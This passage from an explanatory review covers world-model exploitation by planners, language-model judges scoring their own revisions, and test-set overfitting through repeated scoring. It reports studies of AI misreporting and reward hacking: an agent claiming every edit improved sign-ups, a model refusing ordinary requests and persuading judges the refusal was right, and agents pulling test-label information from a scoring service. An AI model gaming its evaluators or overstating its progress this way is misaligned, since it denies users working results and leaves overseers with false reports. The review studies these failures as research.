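The check is less useful when planners rarely lose a working plan. With the check, success fell in five of the six combinations with adversarial rates of 8% or less, in one case from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore suggest measuring a planner's adversarial rate on about 50 problems before deciding whether to add the check.

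### A small error can reverse a ranking

A world model can be nearly right about every single step and still favour the wrong course of action. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, make this precise for policies, which are rules for choosing an action in every situation. The value J of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

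J_real(A) > J_real(B) and J_model(B) > J_model(A)

One of their proofs uses a simple example, a machine that earns one point for every step it keeps running and has two settings. On blue it never breaks down, and on red it has a 1% chance of breaking down for good at each step. The planner's model swaps the two settings, so each of its one-step predictions is off by only one percentage point. If each step counts for a fraction γ of the step before, the planner effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead.

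| γ | Effective horizon | Real value of always blue | Real value of always red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 91 |

In the model, the last two columns change places, so the planner chooses red every time.

The main theorem shows that such reversals are almost unavoidable. If the planner can choose from a continuous range of policies, including ones that mix actions at random, then either the model's ranking of them matches the true ranking exactly, or it reverses the order of at least one pair. The only exceptions are when all the policies have the same value, in reality or in the model. Otherwise, a model that fails to distinguish policies whose true values differ must also reverse the order of some pair.

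Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove this by considering small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's real value but lowers its value in the model, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If no such change exists for any policy, they show that the real ranking and the model's ranking must be identical. The result also holds if the choice is limited to nearly optimal policies. But it guarantees only that a reversed pair exists. The difference in value may be negligible, and a planner may never come across the pair.

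For this reason they also calculate how far ahead a planner can look before reversals become serious. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, let δ be the largest error in the model's one-step probabilities, and let ε be the tolerance. Reality and the model can't favour opposite policies by more than ε each if the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of one point, H is 11 steps. In the machine example, the two settings are then worth 11 and 10 points. Extending the horizon to 101 steps at the same tolerance requires δ = 0.0001, so looking about nine times as far ahead takes a model 100 times as accurate.

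Bhamidipaty and colleagues connect this with an older result. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang and colleagues, 2015) found that a planner should look less far ahead when it has little data to learn its model from. A long horizon encourages planner overfitting, where the planner finds shortcuts that exist only in the model. The formula for H doesn't quite establish that a shorter horizon helps, since in the machine example a planner with a short horizon still picks red, and its owner still loses half the long-run value.

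Looking less far ahead helps when the model is wrong about the distant future. Suppose the model contains a 20-step path to 100 points that does not exist in reality, while a real reward of 20 points lies two steps away. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the imaginary reward counts for 82 points and the real one for 19.6, so the planner pursues the imaginary one. With γ = 0.9, they count for 12.2 and 16.2, so the planner takes the real one. If the distant reward had been real, the shorter horizon would have left the user with 80 fewer points.

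### Errors that affect the decision

A model's prediction error is a poor guide to how well a planner will do with it. Lutter and colleagues found that training a model to predict further ahead kept reducing its error, but on two tasks the reward from planning with it eventually fell. On the ball-and-cup task, a coarse time step gave ten times the error of finer ones, yet planning worked only with the coarse step. The model didn't need to predict the ball's path after a collision, as long as it didn't let the ball pass through the cup.

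Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, separated useful accuracy from overall accuracy in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six describe distractions. Wang and colleagues added random noise to an exact model, either in the numbers that matter or in the distractions. Two of the resulting models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but the planner reached the goal 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other.

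Across 48 models of this kind, success had a rank correlation of −0.32 with total error and −0.98 with error in the relevant numbers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Noise in the relevant numbers did more harm the further ahead the planner looked. Wang and colleagues designed their planner never to read the distractions, so noise in them did no harm at any depth. Which numbers are relevant also depends on the task. When an object's colour determined which of two goals was safe, noise in that colour lowered success from 97% to 82%.

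The pattern did not hold for seven models that Wang and colleagues trained from data, which neither kind of error ranked reliably. Planning with the model that had the lowest relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time, because its simulations drifted away from anything in its training data. Another model was trained on random movements, which rarely included picking up a key, so it failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key afterwards. Every plan that led through the door therefore looked hopeless, and the agent never reached the goal. Because this error made good plans look bad, the planner was stuck rather than overfitted. A mistake about one rare event barely changes an error averaged over thousands of ordinary steps.

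### Stronger optimisers without extra exploitation

Not every study finds that better optimisers exploit the model more. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, tested a method that builds a simpler approximation of the planning problem around the current plan and solves it exactly. The method keeps the new plan if it improves enough in the full model. It repeats this up to 40 times per time step and applies a safety constraint to every step of the plan. In both test tasks, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without touching hazards.

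All the planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts, 2.05 to 2.19 points when planning 10 steps ahead and 2.41 to 2.56 points at 30 steps. Younger's method, when started from a plan found by sampling, overestimated no more than CEM or MPPI did, apart from an insignificant 0.02 points at 30 steps. Without that starting plan, it overestimated more than any other planner at 20 and 30 steps, and in the main comparison it violated the safety rules in 58% of episodes, compared with 21% when it had the starting plan.

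The optimism was equal but still large. At 20 steps, the overestimate was about the same size as the method's average return for a whole episode, which was 2.34 points. Younger attributes the overestimate to how the model learned to value what happens beyond the horizon. That would inflate every plan's score to a similar degree and so do little harm to the ranking.

In the same experiments, sampling too many sequences may have made plans worse at longer horizons. At 20 steps, CEM earned 2.58 points with 512 sequences per round. The published differences imply that it earned only about 1.4 with 95,040 sequences, and that MPPI fell from 2.07 to about 1.7. At 30 steps, MPPI again earned less with more sequences, but CEM hardly changed. Each figure comes from 30 episodes, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

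*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), a gradient-based planner, performed better on average than a sampling planner when both had a good starting policy. On 24 simulated control tasks, its average score was 20.5% higher than that of a system that uses MPPI. The main results measure actual performance, not the gap between predicted and actual returns, so they are only indirect evidence about exploitation of model errors.

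Dream-MPC also searches very little. A trained policy proposes five action sequences, each covering three time steps, and the planner adjusts each sequence once. This takes 15 evaluations of the model per time step, compared with 9,216 for MPPI. The planner also penalises plans for which value estimates disagree, but removing the penalty made little difference on three of four tasks and improved results on the fourth. Adjusting the sequences more times or planning further ahead sometimes made results worse, and Spieler and Behnke suspect that an inaccurate model may be the cause.

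Several differences could explain why these two studies look more reassuring than the results on Wall:

- Younger compares planners with one another, while Tian and colleagues compare a planner's final plan with its own earlier plans. If all planners exploit the model equally, only the second comparison reveals it.
- Both reassuring studies replan after every action, so the robot can correct course before it reaches the part of the plan that the model got wrong. In Tian and colleagues' tests, replanning raised success with CEM from 64% to 70% on Cube, and the round-trip check raised it further to 81%.
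- Dream-MPC looks only three steps ahead, which leaves little room for errors to build up.
- Both methods work best from a sensible first plan, which keeps the search close to behaviour the model has seen. Without its policy, Dream-MPC's score for making a humanoid run fell from 531 to 7.

Safety constraints may also help, but no experiment here isolates their effect. Replanning is not enough, since Lutter and colleagues' planner replanned 50 times a second for the humanoid and still failed.

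### Retraining the model on the planner's own plans

If a search leads to states that the training data didn't cover, the natural response is to collect data there. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) applies this to DINO-WM. The researchers planned in the model, ran the plan in a simulator, added the states the simulator produced to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the cycle.

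They compared it with a method that needs no simulator. For each recorded step, they slightly altered the action and the latent state in the direction that most increased the model's prediction error, and trained the model to still predict the correct next state. All results in the table include replanning.

| Problems solved | Gradient planning, original model | Retrained on the planner's own plans | Retrained on altered data | CEM, original model |
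|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

Retraining on the planner's own plans helped only on PointMaze. Even there it didn't narrow the gap between true and predicted cost, so Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data was not the main problem. Training on altered data narrowed the gap and smoothed the predicted cost as a function of the actions, which removed many local optima. Gradient planning then matched or beat CEM on all four tasks in about a tenth of the time.

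CEM showed almost no gap on PointMaze, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest that sampling is more robust to model errors than following a gradient. But PointMaze with DINO-WM is one of the two combinations on which Tian and colleagues found no adversarial plans. On Wall, with the same world model, CEM went on to fail half of the problems it had solved.

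## Language models grading their own revisions

A program can't check many open-ended goals, such as a sound research design or a web page that will win customers, so developers often have a language model read and score each revision. The judge is frequently the same model that wrote the revision. Usually nothing in the loop can check whether its verdict is right, whereas a program could in the self-critique experiments described earlier.

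### Mistakes that the proposer and the judge share

A model proposes a change to a plan because it considers the change an improvement. A judge that makes the same mistakes will agree, so its approval adds no information. Suppose half of all possible changes are improvements, and a model misjudges one change in five. If it proposes only changes it considers improvements, 80% of its proposals are good. A judge that is equally fallible but makes independent mistakes accepts 64 of every 80 good proposals and 4 of every 20 bad ones, so 94% of the accepted changes are good. A judge with identical mistakes accepts every proposal, so the share of good changes stays at 80%.

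When the same model proposes and judges revisions, both copies have learned the same shortcuts. If they also share a conversation, the judge's context includes the proposer's reasoning and the judge's own earlier advice, and both copies may come to misinterpret the goal in the same way.

Using a different model as judge helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer substantially more often if they are accurate models or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Choosing a judge from another developer may not help at all. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026),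 judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a panel of judges can't average out mistakes that all its members share.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own work, is a separate problem. It may matter less in a refinement loop because every candidate usually comes from the same model, and if the judge overrates them all equally, their ranking doesn't change. It does matter if the loop compares drafts from several models or stops at a fixed score.

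Self-preference also depends on whose work the judge thinks it is rating. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story constraints, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judge did not know who had chosen a set, but returned when a label attributed the set to the judge, even if the label was false. Hiding the author may not be enough to remove the bias in ordinary text, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it even with detailed marking criteria, and found more of it where a judge recognised its own output.

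A model that ranks its own work first isn't necessarily biased. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that in medical conversations, Claude Opus came to prefer its own answers 88% of the time as they improved, yet scored them more harshly than outside judges did.

### Essays that scored higher and got worse

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, were the first to show in a controlled experiment that this kind of loop can raise its own score while human readers see the work get worse. They tested essays rather than plans, starting with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a language model, the judge, scored each essay and gave advice, and another copy, the author, rewrote it. Each essay went through five revisions.

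Pan and colleagues varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds. Across the four combinations, they generated 92 sequences of revisions with GPT-3.5 and another 92 with GPT-4. Three human raters marked each essay from 1 to 10 using the same criteria as the judge. No rater saw more than one version from the same sequence.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off near their peak, while the human scores had fallen by the last revision. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Its scores were still too high, but the human scores also improved in the later rounds.

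GPT-3.5 gave scores close to the human ones when it read each essay separately, without the conversation, so using the same model as author and judge was not enough to inflate the scores here. This weakens one explanation Pan and colleagues offer, that author and judge are susceptible to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. They never paired two different models, so we can't tell from the experiment how much a different judge would have helped.

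Sharing the conversation mattered more. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when both roles saw one earlier round, and larger when both saw three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. This is strange, because the role with the longer history still saw everything the other did. Each combination had only 23 essays, so a real gap may have gone undetected.

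Little evidence supports the obvious precaution of having a fresh session do the review. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts. On a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that are correct, a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. The paper's first version reported that a fresh session did clearly better than a single review in the original session, but this advantage disappeared after Song averaged the runs and excluded one with unverifiable records.

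The essay experiment shows that a loop can inflate a score without any training, just by passing advice and revisions back and forth. Loops that revise written plans work the same way, so they should inflate scores too, although the size of the effect may differ. Plans are also harder to judge than essays. An essay's value lies largely in how it reads, so the human raters could measure it directly, whereas someone who reads a plan can only predict how it will turn out.

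A loop can also do damage when the judge measures its target accurately. Also in 2024, Pan, Jones and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets became more toxic (*Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*). The side effects grew with the number of rounds, and neither better prompts nor larger models eliminated them. The measure of engagement left out toxicity, much as the courier's score counted kilometres and left out punctuality.

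### Research plans graded by a copy of their author

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, provide evidence on actual plans. Their loop improves the proposer through training instead of revising one plan:

1. A language model extracts a research goal from a published paper, along with ten requirements that a good plan should meet.
2. The proposer, a model with 30 billion parameters, sees only the goal and writes a plan of at most 750 words.
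3. A frozen copy of the original proposer sees the requirements as well. It counts a requirement as met only if it finds no fault in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness or needless cost.
4. The score is the share of requirements met, and training makes high-scoring plans more likely.

The judge has the same abilities as the proposer did at the start, but it has information the proposer lacks. Self-grading can therefore work, and up to a point it did. For 100 research goals, Goel and colleagues had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from before and after training, with three experts per goal.

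| Question | Experts preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is more rigorous? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The last row shows a problem that the model missed when grading its own plans. Its grades for cost and effort improved during training, while those from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, got worse. The experts also found the trained model's plans less feasible, in line with Claude Sonnet 4's grades.

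The overall self-graded score rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps it began to diverge from Claude's score. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have raised the self-graded score. The experts rated a version from step 100, so their approval is not evidence about later versions.

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so even the experts' preferences are a proxy for V, and automated judges are a rougher one. On individual goals, a jury of three leading models agreed with the experts only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. *PaperGym* (2026) nevertheless uses a similar training method, in which a frozen copy of the starting model grades research plans.

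### A web page with simulated visitors

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, measured outcomes rather than opinions. An AI agent had six rounds to edit a web page and its sign-up process to get more simulated visitors to sign up. A program that the agent could not access calculated the number of sign-ups from four properties: whether the page had a clear sign-up button, its file size, the number of sign-up steps and the length of the text.

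The loop kept or reverted each change according to one of three evaluators:

- **Self-verdict.** It accepted any change that the agent made and described as an improvement.
- **Judge.** A stronger language model read the complete files, the change and its own past verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can put visitors off.
- **Outcome check.** It accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

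Each evaluator had three runs of six rounds, for 54 changes across all evaluators. The agent called every change an improvement, but 56% of them did not increase sign-ups. The counts of changes below are calculated from the published rates, and sign-ups are averages over three runs that started at 33.3.

| Evaluator | Accepted, out of 18 | Of these, no improvement | Best sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
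|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verdict | 18 | 10 (56%) | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 9 | 4 (44%) | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outcome check | 8 | 0 (by design) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

When the agent judged its own revisions, the page ended 19% below its best result. In one run, removing two steps raised sign-ups from 33 to 47, a clearer headline and button raised them to 95, and removing another step raised them to 104. The agent then added a line about the page's popularity, an email field and a customer's testimonial. These are standard marketing techniques, but in this simulation they lowered sign-ups to 91, even though the agent had reported six improvements in a row.

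Besides accepting four harmful changes, the judge rejected three of the eight real improvements. It therefore approved 63% of the good changes and 40% of the bad ones. Someone who picked nine of the 18 changes at random would do at least this well about a third of the time, so the experiment is too small to show that the judge was better than chance. The 44% also comes from only nine accepted changes.

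To test whether the judge was simply incompetent, Park and Choi ran a second task in which success could be judged from the page alone. The page had to meet five listed requirements, such as containing an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge now accepted every useful change and no useless ones. The self-verdict still accepted every change, though half of them achieved nothing.

Another experiment tested whether the outcome check helped because it gave the agent useful numbers. When the check reported only "accepted" or "rejected", the final result was 110.0 sign-ups, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. The main benefit apparently came from rejecting harmful changes.

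Park and Choi describe the paper as a preliminary draft and the experiment as a pilot, with one agent model, one judge model and one open-ended task. Their simulator responds instantly and without noise, unlike real customers. They had not finished registering their hypotheses before the experiment, and afterwards they changed their definition of false progress. The original definition covered only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, so all three evaluators would score zero under it, because the bad changes they accepted were harmful. Park and Choi claim to have shown only the direction of the effect, not its size.

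Park and Choi's explanation that the judge could not see the evidence it needed has a further difficulty, because the judge could see every property of the page that determined the result. It didn't know how visitors would respond to those properties, and Park and Choi had set those responses themselves. They reply that real visitors are just as hard to predict, citing reports that about two-thirds of the ideas experts find plausible fail to help in online experiments. If so, a judge needs results from testing changes on visitors, which it can't get by reading the page more closely.

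A sign-up count is also not the same as the outcome value. In one round, the agent removed the step that verifies email addresses, and sign-ups rose. The outcome check would count this as progress, but the judge rejected the change because it would let in more unverified accounts. A real business might well reject it too.

### Whether a better judge would help

Park and Choi conclude that what a judge can observe matters more than how good the judge is. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, reach a similar conclusion from a larger set of tests. In one example, an AI assistant told a user that its sources gave no price for adding a second floor to a house. A judge given only this careful answer found no error in three attempts. Given the sources as well, it found the price in the first passage.

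Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On a benchmark of claims drawn from documents, the worst judge with access to the documents had a balanced accuracy of 0.775, while the best judge without them reached 0.587, where 0.5 is guessing.

They then let a model revise its answers using a judge's feedback. The model had to follow instructions containing specific constraints, and the "blind" judge saw the answer but not the instructions.

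| Feedback | Constraints met |
|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 84% |
| Blind judge's criticism | 70% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
| Exact list of unmet constraints | 90% |

Each further round with the blind judge made the answers worse. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints lowered their quality nearly as much. A judge in a fresh session should therefore still see the requirements that the plan has to meet, though not the proposer's conversation.

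A judge can also have the right evidence and fail to use it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. Training then favoured the answers the model had accepted. Zhou limited the reasoning the model could do while answering, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

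Other judges missed most of the errors. A model more than three times as large accepted 77% of the wrong answers. A panel of judges from three developers, which accepted an answer only when every judge agreed, still accepted 55% in one run and an average of 65% over three runs.

Zhou then had the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, without showing it anything new. On a sample of 128 problems, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt merely told it to recompute the answer. The judge had already had enough information, since the model could solve 93% of the problems independently, but seeing a proposed answer first had swayed its judgement.

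Park and Choi's conclusion is therefore too general, though it may hold for their task. A judge that predicted the number of sign-ups before reading the agent's explanation would still not know how visitors respond. Writing an answer first helps only a judge that can find the right answer. When Zhou used judges to choose among 16 candidate programs, writing an answer first helped a model with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse.

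Selection alone inflated the score in that experiment. The gap between the smallest judge's approval rate and the share of programs that passed hidden tests grew from 20 percentage points for a single candidate to 59 for the best of 16. The pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

How much a judge can overstate success depends on how often the proposer is right. Let a be the share of correct answers, and let f and g be the judge's rates of false rejection and false acceptance, as before. Then

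approval rate − a = (1 − a) × g − a × f

which can never exceed 1 − a. In Zhou's main experiment, the limit was 79 points and the actual gap reached 74. When the same model reasoned at length before answering, 84% of its answers were correct at the start, so the limit was 16 points and the gap reached only 9. A judge's inflated score is most dangerous on tasks that the proposer usually fails.

The quality of the reviewer also affects repairs. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers found more errors than any other reviewer but also rejected 35% of the correct answers. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair. A reviewer from another model family made 2.3, and it produced the only significant gain in accuracy.

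Having the judge reason more doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to score well with various judges on general writing and assistance tasks, using a larger model instead of people as the gold standard. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, the trained models eventually got top scores from them while their gold-standard scores fell, and using larger judges only delayed the fall.

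When the judges reasoned before scoring, the gold-standard scores rose as well, but Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that one small model had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that persuaded judges the refusal was correct. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected used this strategy. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate benchmark, where the small model beat a much stronger one in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

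The judges had all the information they needed, since anyone who asks for an essay can see that a refusal isn't one. A second judge also failed as a held-out test, because this gold-standard judge had the same weakness that was exploited during training. In Goel and colleagues' research plans, by contrast, Claude had exposed the divergence.

Open-ended plans rarely have a single right answer that a judge could write down beforehand, so Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a list of criteria instead. Goel and colleagues used such a list, but their self-graded scores still diverged from Claude's after about 120 steps. Liu and colleagues gave a non-reasoning judge criteria written by the gold-standard model. This improved the judge's agreement with that model on ordinary answers, but models trained on its scores still learned to exploit it.

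## Overfitting by scoring repeatedly on the same data

A program that marks answers against a correct key doesn't have a language-model judge's blind spots, but a loop can still overfit to its scores. The program can check a candidate only on a finite set of cases, while the user cares about every case it will later be used on. Let the score U be accuracy on the test set and the outcome value V be accuracy across all those later cases. The scoring error X is then sampling error, which depends only on which cases happened to be in the test set. The candidates in this section are mostly programs and training methods that agents revise between runs.

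### Apparent progress from luck

Suppose an agent tries 100 methods, each of which would get exactly 70% of all cases right, and scores each of them on the same 500 test cases. The standard error of one score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205

or about two percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best method scores about 70 + 2.51 × 2.05 = 75.1%. The extra five points are the optimizer's curse at work, and on new cases the winner gets 70% right like all the others.

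| Methods tried, all with a true accuracy of 70% | Best score on 500 cases | Best score on 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 73.2% | 71.0% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 71.6% |
| 1,000 | 76.6% | 72.1% |

In such a run, the second method has a one-in-two chance of beating the first, the third has a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. A keep-or-revert loop would therefore keep, on average, 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4 revisions after the first draft. Most would come early, so a graph of the best score would climb and then level off, much as it does in a successful search.

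The table assumes the methods make independent mistakes. Similar methods tend to fail on the same cases, so their scores vary less and luck has less effect.

### Choosing candidates by their earlier scores

If someone fixes a list of k candidates before scoring any of them, the effect of luck is easy to limit. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard bound for a test set of n cases:

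P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

For 100 candidates and 500 cases, this gives a 95% chance that every score is within 9.1 points of the candidate's true accuracy. Increasing the number of candidates to 10,000 widens the margin to only 11.4 points.

A refinement loop has no fixed list of candidates, because the proposer sees the earlier scores before it writes the next one. As an extreme example, suppose an agent takes a test of 500 yes-or-no questions and knows nothing about any of them. It submits 100 lists of random answers, reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, and then takes the majority vote of all 100 lists on each question. Each adjusted list is right on about 51.8% of the test questions, and the vote is right more often because it combines these slight advantages.

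| Lists submitted | Score of the luckiest single list | Score of the majority vote | Accuracy of either on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.6% | 64% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 57.2% | 87% | 50% |

The vote does so well because the agent built its final list from the scores, which contain information about the hidden answers. The vote's advantage at first grows with √k, while that of the luckiest single list grows roughly with √(ln k).

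This kind of overfitting can happen without a deliberate trick. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) cites a simulation by the statistician David Freedman in which an analyst picks the variables that seem related to an outcome, then fits a regression to them on the same data. The regression shows significant relationships even when none exist. A loop that merges the best features of its near-misses runs a similar risk.

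Dwork and colleagues also give a way to calculate how much error adaptive choice can add. If all the feedback so far fits in b bits, there are at most 2^b possible histories, so a given proposer could submit at most 2^b different candidates next. The bound for a fixed list then applies with 2^b in place of k. An exact score on 500 cases takes about nine bits. Before the hundredth candidate, the agent has received nearly 890 bits, and the bound on that candidate's error is 79 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Real errors are usually far smaller, but the calculation suggests that revealing less in each round would help.

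### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit predictions again and again and a public leaderboard shows their scores. It changes one rule. If a submission beats the team's previous best by more than a fixed margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. With a margin of two points, a series of submissions might look like this:

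| Submission | Accuracy on the test set | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 70% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 70% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 72% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 72% |

The displayed score can rise only about 50 times between 0 and 100%, however many submissions a team makes. In most rounds, the team learns only that its score hasn't improved by enough. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points out that the Ladder's guarantee depends on how short a description of the whole exchange can be, which is the same counting argument as before.

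With a suitable margin, the error of the best score after k submissions on n test examples grows no faster than about (log k / n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the team uses. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √k. No method can guarantee an error below about √(log k / n), even when the submissions are fixed in advance.

The Ladder's guarantee is loose in absolute terms. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 test cases, Blum and Hardt's theorem gives a 95% chance that the displayed best score is within about 16 points of the truth. With the same numbers, the voting trick inflates an ordinary leaderboard's score by only 10 points. But after 100,000 submissions, the trick would inflate that score by 49 points, while the Ladder's error limit would rise only to about 18.

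Blum and Hardt's experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Under a deliberate attack, an ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's scores had only a small bias. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly.

The Ladder is easy to use in a hill-climbing loop, which only has to check whether a candidate beats the best so far. But the Ladder guarantees the accuracy of only the best score and gives no estimate for the other candidates. It also hides small gains. If an agent finds four real improvements of half a point each and submits them one at a time, a two-point margin rejects them all, and the reported score stays flat. A wide margin therefore reduces overfitting but can leave the search stuck.

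*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one participant holds M accounts, each with its own Ladder, the test set must grow in proportion to M/ε³ to keep the error within ε. Nine parallel agents that share their findings are in the same position as one participant with nine accounts, so using a single Ladder for the whole team avoids the need for a larger test set.

### The reusable holdout

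Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, suits an analyst who has one dataset to work on and a second, the holdout, for checking results:

1. The analyst calculates a result on the working data, such as a model's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout compares it with the same result on the holdout.
3. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close.
4. If they differ, the analyst gets a corrected estimate with some random noise added.

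Suppose a model gets 92% of the working data right and 91% of the holdout. The analyst hears only that 92% is about right, and so learns almost nothing about the individual holdout cases. If the next model gets 97% and 90%, the analyst might see 90.4%, which is the holdout score with noise added. The noise makes it hard to infer the results for individual cases.

The number of results that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits is at most about the square of that size. An analyst who rarely overfits can therefore reuse the same data for a very long time. Unlike the Ladder, Thresholdout gives an answer for every candidate.

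Neither method provides a held-out test in the strict sense, because the loop still uses the answers to choose candidates. Both assume the test cases are a random sample of the cases the user cares about. They can't help if the sample comes from the wrong source or the test omits part of the goal.

### Nine agents with unlimited scoring

Two studies that Anthropic published in 2026 had AI agents search for better ways to train language models. The earlier one, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, concerns training a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

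PGR = (method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on the true labels. If the weak model gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

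The agents didn't have the test labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set, so the 0.97 result doesn't come from a held-out test. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. It kept the model with the luckiest seed, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Agents also found ways to extract information about the test labels from the scoring service.

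Limiting the number of submissions suppressed these tactics only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours, which was too strict to be practical. Under looser limits, the agents chose their submissions more carefully but still used the same tactics. The Ladder and Thresholdout instead limit how much each answer reveals.

Other shortcuts exploited real patterns in the data rather than sampling error. On a mathematics dataset, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. On a coding dataset, they grouped solutions by the language model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Such patterns persist in new cases from the same source, so neither a larger test set nor a reusable holdout would expose them. Methods that exploited them even did well on the harder problems that Wen and colleagues had set aside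 to test generalisation. The researchers had tried to remove such patterns beforehand but predicted none of the agents' tricks.

A better test is whether a method works on a different kind of data. Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat task and applied them to mathematics and coding, adjusting their settings but not their design. The top-scoring method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. That success on both datasets is stronger evidence for the top method than its score of 0.97, which unlimited scoring may have inflated.

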